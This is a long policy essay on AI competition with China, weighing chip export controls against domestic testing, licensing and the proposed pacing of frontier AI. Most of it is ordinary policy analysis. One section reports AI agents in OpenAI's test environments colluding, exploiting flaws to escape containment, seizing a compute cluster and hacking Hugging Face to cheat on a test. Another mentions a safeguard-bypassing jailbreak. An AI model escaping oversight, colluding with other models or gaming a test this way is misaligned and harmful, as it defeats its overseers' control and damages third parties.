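Robert Wright objects to the idea of winning the competition. In *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, written for his newsletter Nonzero the week Trump approved H200 sales to China, he criticizes "China-hawk accelerationists", who want to advance AI as fast as possible at home and keep chips from China. He is almost as critical of people who worry about AI safety and support the controls, and names Zvi Mowshowitz. Wright says a country can regulate its own laboratories perfectly and still suffer a pandemic that someone starts with AI in a laxer country. He thinks preventing this requires close international cooperation, which is unlikely between two governments that are each trying to win.

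He also complains that supporters of the controls get vague when he asks what America would do with its advantage. Smith's January essay does give an answer, which is to wait until China is less dangerous. That doesn't help with Wright's pandemic, but it isn't an argument against safety rules at home either. The lead Smith wants to protect depends on chips, and testing a model for a few weeks doesn't take any away from the company that built it.

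Wright would offer to relax the chip controls to the extent that China helps build international rules for AI. ChinaTalk is pessimistic about such deals and says an understanding on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping lasted perhaps three months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts the value of the offer, because controls on chips and hardware won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

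The offer also looks weaker now that Beijing has turned away most of the H200s it could have had. Beijing might concede more in exchange for Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist whom Jo interviewed, suspects that China publicizes its EUV prototypes partly to persuade America and its allies to lift their restrictions on EUV machines. Smith and McGuire would be less willing to trade away those restrictions than any others.

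## Late 2025 to summer 2026: whether testing and licensing would cost the United States its lead

The idea that the United States is racing China on AI can be used to argue against domestic rules, because China is close behind and every delay is dangerous, or for them, because the lead from chip controls leaves time for caution.

The investor Marc Andreessen took the first view in an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes. He called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. President Trump reached a similar conclusion, though he started from the belief that America was already ahead. In May 2026 he refused to sign a draft order on testing AI models. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

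Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, took the other view in 2025 when he told Klein that he would ideally use the lead for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a similar view in June 2026. He described both chip controls and transparency laws as measures that safety advocates had backed to "preserve optionality" while they waited for better evidence of what AI could do.

The United States can be cautious and still stay ahead only if its lead is long enough. Suppose a rule actually set American AI back by 30 days. That would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead if China is three to six months behind, as Sebastian Mallaby estimated in 2026, or 4–8% if China is one to two years behind.

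### What abundance writers have said about rules at home

Among abundance writers, Noah Smith warned most clearly about delay, in his January 2025 post on DeepSeek. He opposed disclosure requirements and liability but supported public spending on monitoring and alignment research, so he objected to slowing companies down, not to safety work. He later argued for chip controls as a deterrent to war, which is compatible with a few weeks of testing.

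IFP supports chip controls. In early 2025 it proposed that the AI Safety Institute test models, including unreleased ones, but it didn't ask for the institute to have the power to stop a release. Such testing can run while a company prepares its launch, so it needn't reduce the US lead.

The government had built some of this capacity by the spring of 2026, though companies took part voluntarily. According to Lawfare, the institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements dating from 2024 to evaluate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

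Dean Ball's combination of views is almost the opposite of Smith's. In January 2025 he doubted that AI safety or military supremacy required the chip controls, yet he has proposed a federal AI safety law with disclosure requirements much like California's. After serving as a White House adviser, he and Kevin Frazier proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" period before release, as Frazier and a co-author recall in Lawfare. If chip controls were what made people comfortable with safety rules, Smith should be less worried about disclosure than Ball.

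Other abundance writers' positions are less clear. Klein feared in 2025 that the race was making both countries reckless, but told Buchanan he didn't know how to get the balance of regulation right. Thompson's "Thucydides stimulus" was about learning to build, and is compatible with any view of model testing.

In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, a September post, Yglesias (2026) traces his interest in AI safety to March 2021, when the journalist Kelsey Piper came on his podcast to argue for caring about it. This shows that he is concerned about the danger, but not whether he wants disclosure, testing, licensing or none of them.

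James Pethokoukis, who addresses his newsletter to "pro-growth/progress/abundance" readers, wrote *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026) the week Trump was due to sign the order. He holds the view in the title, but so could someone who backs chip controls as a way to buy time for testing.

### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

Scott Alexander tried to quantify the loss in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released as audio on December 2. Alexander is not an abundance writer and counts himself part of the AI safety movement.

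He divides the race into compute, the models companies train with it, and the applications of those models. America has about ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years, or between half a generation and a full generation of models. A model's quality depends mainly on the compute that went into it, so the advantage carries over to models.

He expects China to do best in applications, because it manufactures more and can override worries about lost jobs. He says Beijing plans to stay a year or two behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and missile systems faster than America does, and that it expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips.

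Alexander then works out what safety rules would cost. He looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Ball's federal proposal, which mostly ask the largest companies to:

- publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow
- leave whistleblowers alone
- check whether a model can help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and tell the government if it can.

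He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such checks, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a company would spend $25 million on the same work and expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the checks would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With the combined 2% increase, America could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of 10 times.

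He contrasts this with Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. That law regulates applications, where he thinks China is the stronger competitor, and he considers it a much bigger threat to America's position. Ball had complained about similar bills in early 2025.

Chip sales would cost far more than any of these rules, in Alexander's view. He cites IFP's estimates for the B30A to argue that they could shrink America's advantage in new compute from about 30 times to 1.7. The 1.7 comes from one of IFP's harsher scenarios, in which China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned chips and factories can't make more. The 30 ignores smuggling. His point holds with milder numbers, though, as a rough conversion into time shows. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and each further multiplication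 of compute is worth a proportional amount of time, then:

time lost = log₁₀(old advantage ÷ new advantage) × 12 to 24 months

| Change | Time lost |
|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days |
| A 30-day wait that sets back all American work | 30 days |
| H200 sales that went ahead in 2026 (21 to about 17.5) | 1 to 2 months |
| Mildest B30A sales scenario (11.7 to 4.0) | 6 to 11 months |
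| The scenario Alexander cites, allowing for smuggling (11.2 to 1.7) | 10 to 20 months |

The last three rows overstate the first-year loss because they are calculated as if one year's new chips were the whole stock. Even so, rules like SB 53 cause a tiny loss compared with large chip sales. The loss from a month's wait is about five to ten times the loss from the 2%, and comparable to the loss from the modest H200 sales that Washington allowed.

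Alexander's conversion may also overstate how much lead time compute provides. If Mallaby is right that Chinese models are only three to six months behind, then a tenfold compute advantage provides much less than a year. Chip sales and testing budgets would both affect the lead less than the table implies, but a month's delay would still shorten it by a month.

Alexander also argues that safety rules might even help America. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models from theft, which also makes Chinese spying harder. Chips that transmit their location would expose smugglers. Modest rules now might also reduce the chance of an accident that leads the government to overreact.

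Alexander is harshest on people who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it chips, and he names David Sacks as one of them. Some of them say a chip shortage only makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Alexander asks whether they would also welcome strict safety rules as a way to toughen American engineers, and says they then lose interest in the argument.

### Krishnan's reply

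In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. He thinks Alexander has measured the wrong thing, because hiring evaluators is cheap but every team that must consult them works more slowly. He adds that ambitious young researchers may not want to join a company with more compliance work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, he says, and they slow the business down by far more than 2.5%.

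The Facebook example illustrates the slowdown Krishnan has in mind, but he has no measurement of it, and he admits that the company presumably thinks its lawyers are worth it. He also says that the big laboratories already spend enormous sums on testing their models. If so, much of the friction already exists, and a law requiring tests would add only the friction of whatever testing companies don't already do by choice. Alexander meant his jump from a thousandth to 1% to include delay, but the 1% figure rests on a few conversations with people in the industry.

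Krishnan also doubts that China will stay content to follow. DeepSeek's founder has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has a record of moving money quickly once it decides something is strategic. This is a good reason not to treat Beijing's current plan as permanent. It weakens the estimate less, because Chinese companies would still be short of chips if the government changed that plan.

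His third worry is that rules accumulate, as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security did after September 11. He cites laws on deepfakes, chatbots and algorithmic discrimination along with the safety bills. He says Colorado's law shows that rules for models already affect applications, but that law was written for applications, which is why Alexander treated it separately.

To show how much depends on assumptions, Krishnan lists five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how soon China catches up. Four settings for each give 1,024 possible worlds, and he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assign them probabilities. He doesn't claim the results are accurate. His simpler decision tree is more useful. In it, safety rules do the most harm if AI can rapidly improve itself, China is close behind, and the rules slow companies down. They do little harm if America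 has a durable tenfold advantage in compute.

The two writers hold similar positions on policy. Krishnan thinks chip embargoes are probably good even though they help Huawei, and he sees some value in transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release. He also says most of the proposed rules don't yet threaten to make America "the Brussels of AI". Alexander has the stronger argument on disclosure laws, whose costs are small on any plausible estimate. Krishnan's point about speed matters more for licensing, where the main drawback is the delay between finishing a model and getting a decision on it.

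### The executive order of June 2026

That spring, the debate in Washington was mostly about how long before release the government should see new models. After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, the White House drafted an order under which laboratories could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days. Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the first draft, called the change a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying releases.

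If he is right, a month of testing would barely shorten the lead, presumably because companies already spend about that long preparing a finished model for launch. Three months of testing would be harder to fit in. If it delayed a launch by the full 90 days, it would erase at least half of the lead Mallaby estimates.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators could share information about software flaws. Under its terms, nothing in the order created a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it relied on no statute that allowed licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

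The order also created a security risk. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that a government store of sensitive details about models would be a target for attackers. Companies that took part could also expect detailed questions about their training data and how their models are built. People who support testing as a way to protect the US lead have to make sure that it doesn't make those details easier for China to steal.

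### How an export rule took an American model offline

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic telling it to cut off every foreign national's access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general release with strict safeguards, and Mythos 5 was a less restricted counterpart. The cutoff applied to foreign nationals in America and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

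The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could yield a working cyberweapon. The government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball describes the same sequence and says it is unclear which officials were involved, how serious the jailbreak was and why Anthropic didn't comply.

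Commerce used the same kind of letter that had stopped advanced-chip sales to China. Such a letter lets BIS require a single company to get a licence, effective immediately and without the usual public notice. Export law covers technology as well as goods. If someone in America gives a foreigner controlled technology, the law can treat that as an export to the foreigner's home country (a "deemed export").

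But a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology. A user of Fable types a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release stretches the term considerably. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

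Commerce's best counterargument would be distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had done this to its models. But the Harvard Law Review notes that the rules on deemed exports leave out finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that analogy, a model's reply wouldn't count as an export just because a rival could use it for distillation.

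The letter's citations were odd. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but shut out every foreign national and did not say what military use it feared. The weights would have been the easiest part of a model to control, but the export-control category for them had disappeared along with Biden's diffusion rule.

On June 23 a legal technology company sued, arguing that access isn't an export. The government lifted the restrictions before July, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards and argues that the ban was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

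The takedown shows that treating AI as a race with China can lead to more control over American companies as well as less. In May, Trump had cited the lead over China as a reason to ask less of these companies. In June, his officials used a law meant to keep technology from rivals, and they moved faster than any safety bill could have. Someone who sees a frontier model as a strategic asset has reason to want it built quickly and to want the government to decide who may use it.

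The effect on the lead is hard to measure. Nineteen days is 3–5% of a lead of one to two years, but other American models stayed online and Anthropic could presumably keep training its next one. A longer ban would have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models they were supposed to fix. Fortune (2026) said the restoration would please security teams that wanted to use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. Patel had given this kind of head start as a reason to want a lead, and the government's ban used up part of it.

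### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

At first the government reportedly had no plans to treat other companies' models the same way. But two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this, and the government didn't need to send a letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

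The journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded from this that Anthropic had not been a special case. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee 2026) described OpenAI's model as waiting for government approval. Adam Conner makes the fullest case for calling the arrangement licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government force a competitor's product offline is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. In August the administration reportedly finished the "voluntary framework" the order had called for and declined to publish it.

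In October, Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) again calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and says the public still doesn't know which models it covers or who may read the framework. He seems right about licensing, because a rule that a model may not be released until the government agrees is a licensing requirement, whatever the order calls it, and the GPT-5.6 launch followed that rule. It is less certain that the government would enforce the rule against a company that refused, since OpenAI complied and the legal theory behind the Anthropic letter is weak.

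Conner does want Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and define a process. He notes that Amodei had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

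### What abundance writers made of it

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, responded within two days. He and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote a post calling the dispute "no surprise", according to R Street's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). They criticised the government's escalation and addressed their argument even to people who dislike Anthropic's regulatory strategy.

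The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary licence, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get one. It said even the administration didn't seem to know what safeguards would be enough.

This resembles the abundance writers' complaint that a builder can obey every rule and still have to prove it in court. A company with a new model in June 2026 was worse off in one respect, because it had no published rules to obey. Even a chip exporter can look up the performance limits and knows the reviewing departments have 30 days to respond.

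But the summer's events don't fit the rest of the vetocracy critique. One government made the decision on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had its answer in 12 days, much faster than a power line gets approved. Nobody sued to stop the model, and no neighbours or committees held it up. Officials' discretion made the process both fast and arbitrary. Adding hearings and appeals would make it fairer but slower, so a writer who dislikes both delay and arbitrary power has to choose how much of each to accept. Published standards with a short deadline would be the obvious compromise, since they reduce officials' discretion without giving anyone else a veto.

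The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, objects to requiring government approval for AI releases, even under good rules. It argues that a White House able to block a laboratory's revenue can demand concessions, which might start with safety and extend to what a model may say. It compares this to China, whose government decides which AI products its citizens can use. The danger is plausible, since the Trump administration had already issued an order against "woke AI" and was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting. The objection applies most to approval by the president's own staff, and much less to disclosure or tests whose results can't block a release.

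The events of June can also be read as evidence for either side of the debate between Alexander and Krishnan. A programme that was voluntary on June 2 was close to compulsory by the end of the month, which resembles the accumulation of rules that Krishnan feared. But the change came from officials who had opposed the safety laws he worried about, not from such laws. One model's abilities alarmed these officials, and they used the most readily available power they had. That is closer to Alexander's prediction that a government without modest rules will overreact, except that no catastrophe had happened, and California already had a disclosure law that didn't prevent the officials' reaction.

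Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), writing in Lawfare on the day the models returned, think Washington has its priorities backwards. They argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that America could regulate it at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do. Smith would reject their claim about export controls, while Alexander would agree that domestic regulation needn't stifle competition. An American law setting out what developers must test and how soon officials must answer would have given Anthropic and OpenAI rules to plan around in June. In October they still had only a framework that the government refused to publish.

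## September to November 2026: calls to slow down and the condition that China slow down too

Until the autumn of 2026, people in Washington argued about whether weeks or months of testing would make America lose its lead. In September the heads of several American AI companies said that AI development as a whole was moving too fast and should slow down. Nobody knew whether China would slow down too.

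### The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that AI agents began escaping from OpenAI's controls in May and hacking other companies in July. Fist and Khan, who work at IFP, describe how it happened. OpenAI was training and testing copies of unreleased models in isolated environments. The copies found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared the software flaws they discovered, used them to escape, and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. From there they hacked into several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on a test.

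OpenAI disclosed the attack at the end of July, but outsiders didn't learn until August how much worse it had been than the first announcements implied. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened to the company.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post got about 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%.

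Smith pointed out in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that none of this was new. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and in a 2024 survey the median AI researcher gave a catastrophe on that scale a 5–10% chance. Yglesias had heard such things so often that at first he didn't think Coxon's departure was important. He later decided it mattered because Coxon had stopped building AI, which most people assume anyone who really thought it was dangerous would do. Warnings from people who keep building it sound like marketing.

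### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The following weekend, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slowdown. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had been drastically faster since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as badly. He feared that such a group might take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

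Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order, so American companies could begin without China. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly supported him.

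Klein complained to Buchanan in 2025 that people who expected AGI had almost nothing to propose beyond chip controls. Amodei gives a better account of what to do with extra time. He writes that models in 2023 were so weak that studying them to learn how to control dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models can now cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can find out why they do it and how to prevent it.

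He thinks an extra year or two for this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, would greatly reduce the risk. He also says that America wouldn't lose its lead through coordinated pacing. It would be hard for America to take the extra time and keep its lead unless China slowed down too, because a delay of one to two years is as long as the whole lead Scott Alexander estimates and at least twice the three to six months Sebastian Mallaby gave.

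### What abundance writers made of the slowdown

Yglesias wants to stop "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement". Testing models before release wouldn't prevent this, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. In his September 14 post, he offers a simple plan and a not-so-simple one, and sets out to tell worried AI professionals what they should do and to give the right "order of operations" for prevention.

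He also complains that opponents of any AI regulation would rather call worried people weird than answer them. He grants that the worried people are eccentric, but says they saw where the technology was going long before almost anyone else, and that the founders of most unlikely companies that succeed are eccentric too.

Four days earlier a reader had asked Yglesias whether an international slowdown would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), he replied that people wrongly subtract data-centre construction from economic growth and assume nothing would replace it, when the resources now going into AI wouldn't otherwise sit idle. His answer fits the abundance agenda, since electricians now working on data centres could work on apartments instead.

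Smith's emphasis had changed since his January 2025 warning about delay. In his September 14 post, he argues that the safety discussion leaves out the need for both sceptics and China to be "properly scared". He still sees China as the obstacle, but now treats its attitude as something to change.

Even without a treaty, a government that thinks self-improving AI might escape its control has a reason to hold back, whatever its rivals do. But Chinese leaders who came to believe in very powerful AI might be even more afraid of America getting it first, and so speed up.

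Thompson's contribution, *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), came out on September 24. He says he often hears people reason as follows:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So America can't slow down.

Thompson noticed that very intelligent people in the industry kept telling him they weren't China experts and then defending a strategy that depended on understanding China. He isn't one either, so he spent two weeks asking a dozen experts.

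Their answers suggest that Chinese interest in AI goes beyond its use in factories. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says China's leaders care more about AI than about any other technology, but see it as a way to improve other industries. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder told investors he was devoted to building AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots learning from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software suddenly improving itself. She links this difference to China's shortage of chips and strength in robotics.

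If Qian is right, the two governments would find it hard to agree on what to slow down, because a limit on using AI to do AI research would restrict the American route much more than the Chinese one.

### IFP's case for preparing to slow down

IFP gave the most detailed answer of any abundance organisation. Late in the summer, Smith published a post by Fist and Khan about an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies. The employees had asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

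Fist and Khan were unsure how soon AI would fully automate that research, though they cited a forecast from the evaluator METR that AI would be doing over 99% of the tasks by 2032. They saw three serious dangers if full automation came quickly: AI might help someone design a virus before anyone had a defence, models might escape control, and one company might become far more powerful than everyone else. They wanted the government to prepare now in ways that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

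They define pacing narrowly. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move people and computing power into spreading existing AI or making future AI safer. They argue that pacing done this way needn't slow innovation overall. They also fear what politicians might do in a crisis without preparation, citing a proposed ban on AI data centres. By mid-September Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years for people who work on it.

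One of the seven goals they set for the government is to extend the American lead, because a longer lead gives the country more time to manage the risks. IFP thus treats competition with China as a reason to prepare for caution. Another goal is to keep open the possibility of cooperation with other countries. A reader objected that extending the lead seems to require the acceleration that pacing is supposed to prevent. Chip controls are one way to avoid this conflict, because they can lengthen the lead by holding China back, as Buchanan had told Klein.

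### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, Amodei proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, outsiders would test and audit them, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A speed limit would stop AI from fully taking over its own development. The government could block training it considered too risky.

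The plan ranges from disclosure to mandatory delay. The power to block training would be more like licensing if a company had to wait for an answer before it started training.

The most unusual part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These steps barely affect America's lead while other American companies are close behind Anthropic and don't wait.

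The plan depends on chip controls, though they aren't among the five principles. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he treats the race as a limit on how long the United States can delay, and the chip controls raise that limit.

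### What two waits a year would cost

Suppose a company produces a much stronger model twice a year and waits 90 days each time. If all its work stopped during the waits, it would lose 180 days, or about six months, every year. If every American company did the same, then:

lead after a year = lead now − time America loses + time China loses

It is uncertain how much of its lead America can spare. Mallaby's and Alexander's estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and companies in both countries have since released better models. CFR described a string of Chinese models released over the summer that competed with Western ones, which fits the shorter estimate better.

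But a wait wouldn't stop all work. A company could still use its engineers and its older models, and would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, then:

time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* at 1.5, a company takes 90 days to do what the new model would have helped it do in 60, so each wait sets it back 30 days. The table shows what remains of the American lead after a year if China doesn't slow down at all.

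| Waits during the year | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months | Lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 14 days, all work stops | 2 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Two of 60 days, all work stops | China ahead by 1 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Two of 90 days, all work stops | China ahead by 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Two of 90 days, work goes on without the new model (*s* = 1.5) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 22 |

The claim that America can't slow down unless China does is therefore true if the lead is short and the waits use up a lot of it, and false, at least for the first year, if the lead is a year or more. But each new wait shortens the lead further. Two full stops a year would use up a 12-month lead in two years, which is also how long they would take to give Amodei the first of his extra years.

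The entries that put China ahead are the least certain. Chorzempa says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work in alignment and security. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up, but they would then have to advance without new American work to build on.

### Smith's doubts about the intelligence explosion

The value of *s* depends on a dispute that Smith reviewed on November 20 in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself smarter at an ever faster rate.

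Ramez Naam argued on Smith's blog that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that each gain needs exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of progress was costing more. METR, however, studied Anthropic's private data and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's recent acceleration. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that AI had gone from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for AI to make similar progress in it.

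If the sceptics are right, *s* is close to 1, so a speed limit gives up little of the lead but also prevents little. If METR and Patel are right, it gives up much more of the lead but is also much more useful. A government can therefore adopt a limit without first settling the dispute, because it loses little of the lead if the limit isn't needed.

Smith increasingly doubted that the explosion was the right thing to discuss. In his introduction to IFP's post, he wrote that he fears AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing "superviruses" that a person or a rogue AI releases. That doesn't require an explosion, and Fist and Khan note that current models can already design working viral genomes. A speed limit on AI research might delay such a virus, but it wouldn't stop anyone from misusing an existing American or Chinese model.

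### How much time chip controls could add

Chip controls add time mainly by keeping the US lead from shrinking. Alexander assumes that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. On that assumption, blocking B30A sales would preserve 6 to 11 months of the lead in the mildest sales scenario. That would more than cover two 90-day waits, even if all work stopped during them.

If ten times as much compute is worth only Mallaby's three to six months, the same refusal preserves one and a half to three months. That is roughly enough for two waits in which work continues, but well short of the six months that two full stops would take. Both figures are on the high side because they leave out older chips.

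Chip export controls may become more valuable as AI takes over more of the research, because a country's computing power will then determine how many AI systems it can run as researchers.

### Would a slowdown be a gift to China or to Anthropic?

President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. But China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposed slowdown as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Trump and Beijing can't both be right about who would gain. Chinese officials had reason to suspect a plan that asked China to slow down while America denied it the best chips. Trump's objection is stronger against a slowdown by America alone, which is dangerous in the table only when the lead is short.

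David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). He meant that a company was asking for rules that would serve its own interests. By then the plan had also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Some people who support regulation share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, and wants rules that change the incentives. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition while preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want Amodei to decide the pace. Amodei gives the critics some support in his September essay by promising that developers won't lose their "commercial advantage" under coordinated pacing, since a rule that slows every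 company equally suits the leading company best.

The details of the plan fit the charge less well. A company usually captures regulation by getting rules that burden smaller rivals. A wait before using a much stronger model would first burden the few companies that build such models, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants outsiders to do the checking, and in November he warned that large technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much. That could mean the rules would help Anthropic, or just that 14 days is a short wait.

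Regulatory capture is a good reason to be careful about who writes and enforces the law. The law may still be necessary, since a company can profit from a rule that everyone else needs.

### Is there a single race to win?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei claims more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he demonstrates. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead is in, how large it has to be, and how long it has to last. He also asks why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy, engineers and alliances. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

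Sheehan similarly told Thompson that he thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if both slowed down but neither wants to slow down alone. But he doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China it's all over, but Sheehan reports that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that AI could disable America's nuclear forces.

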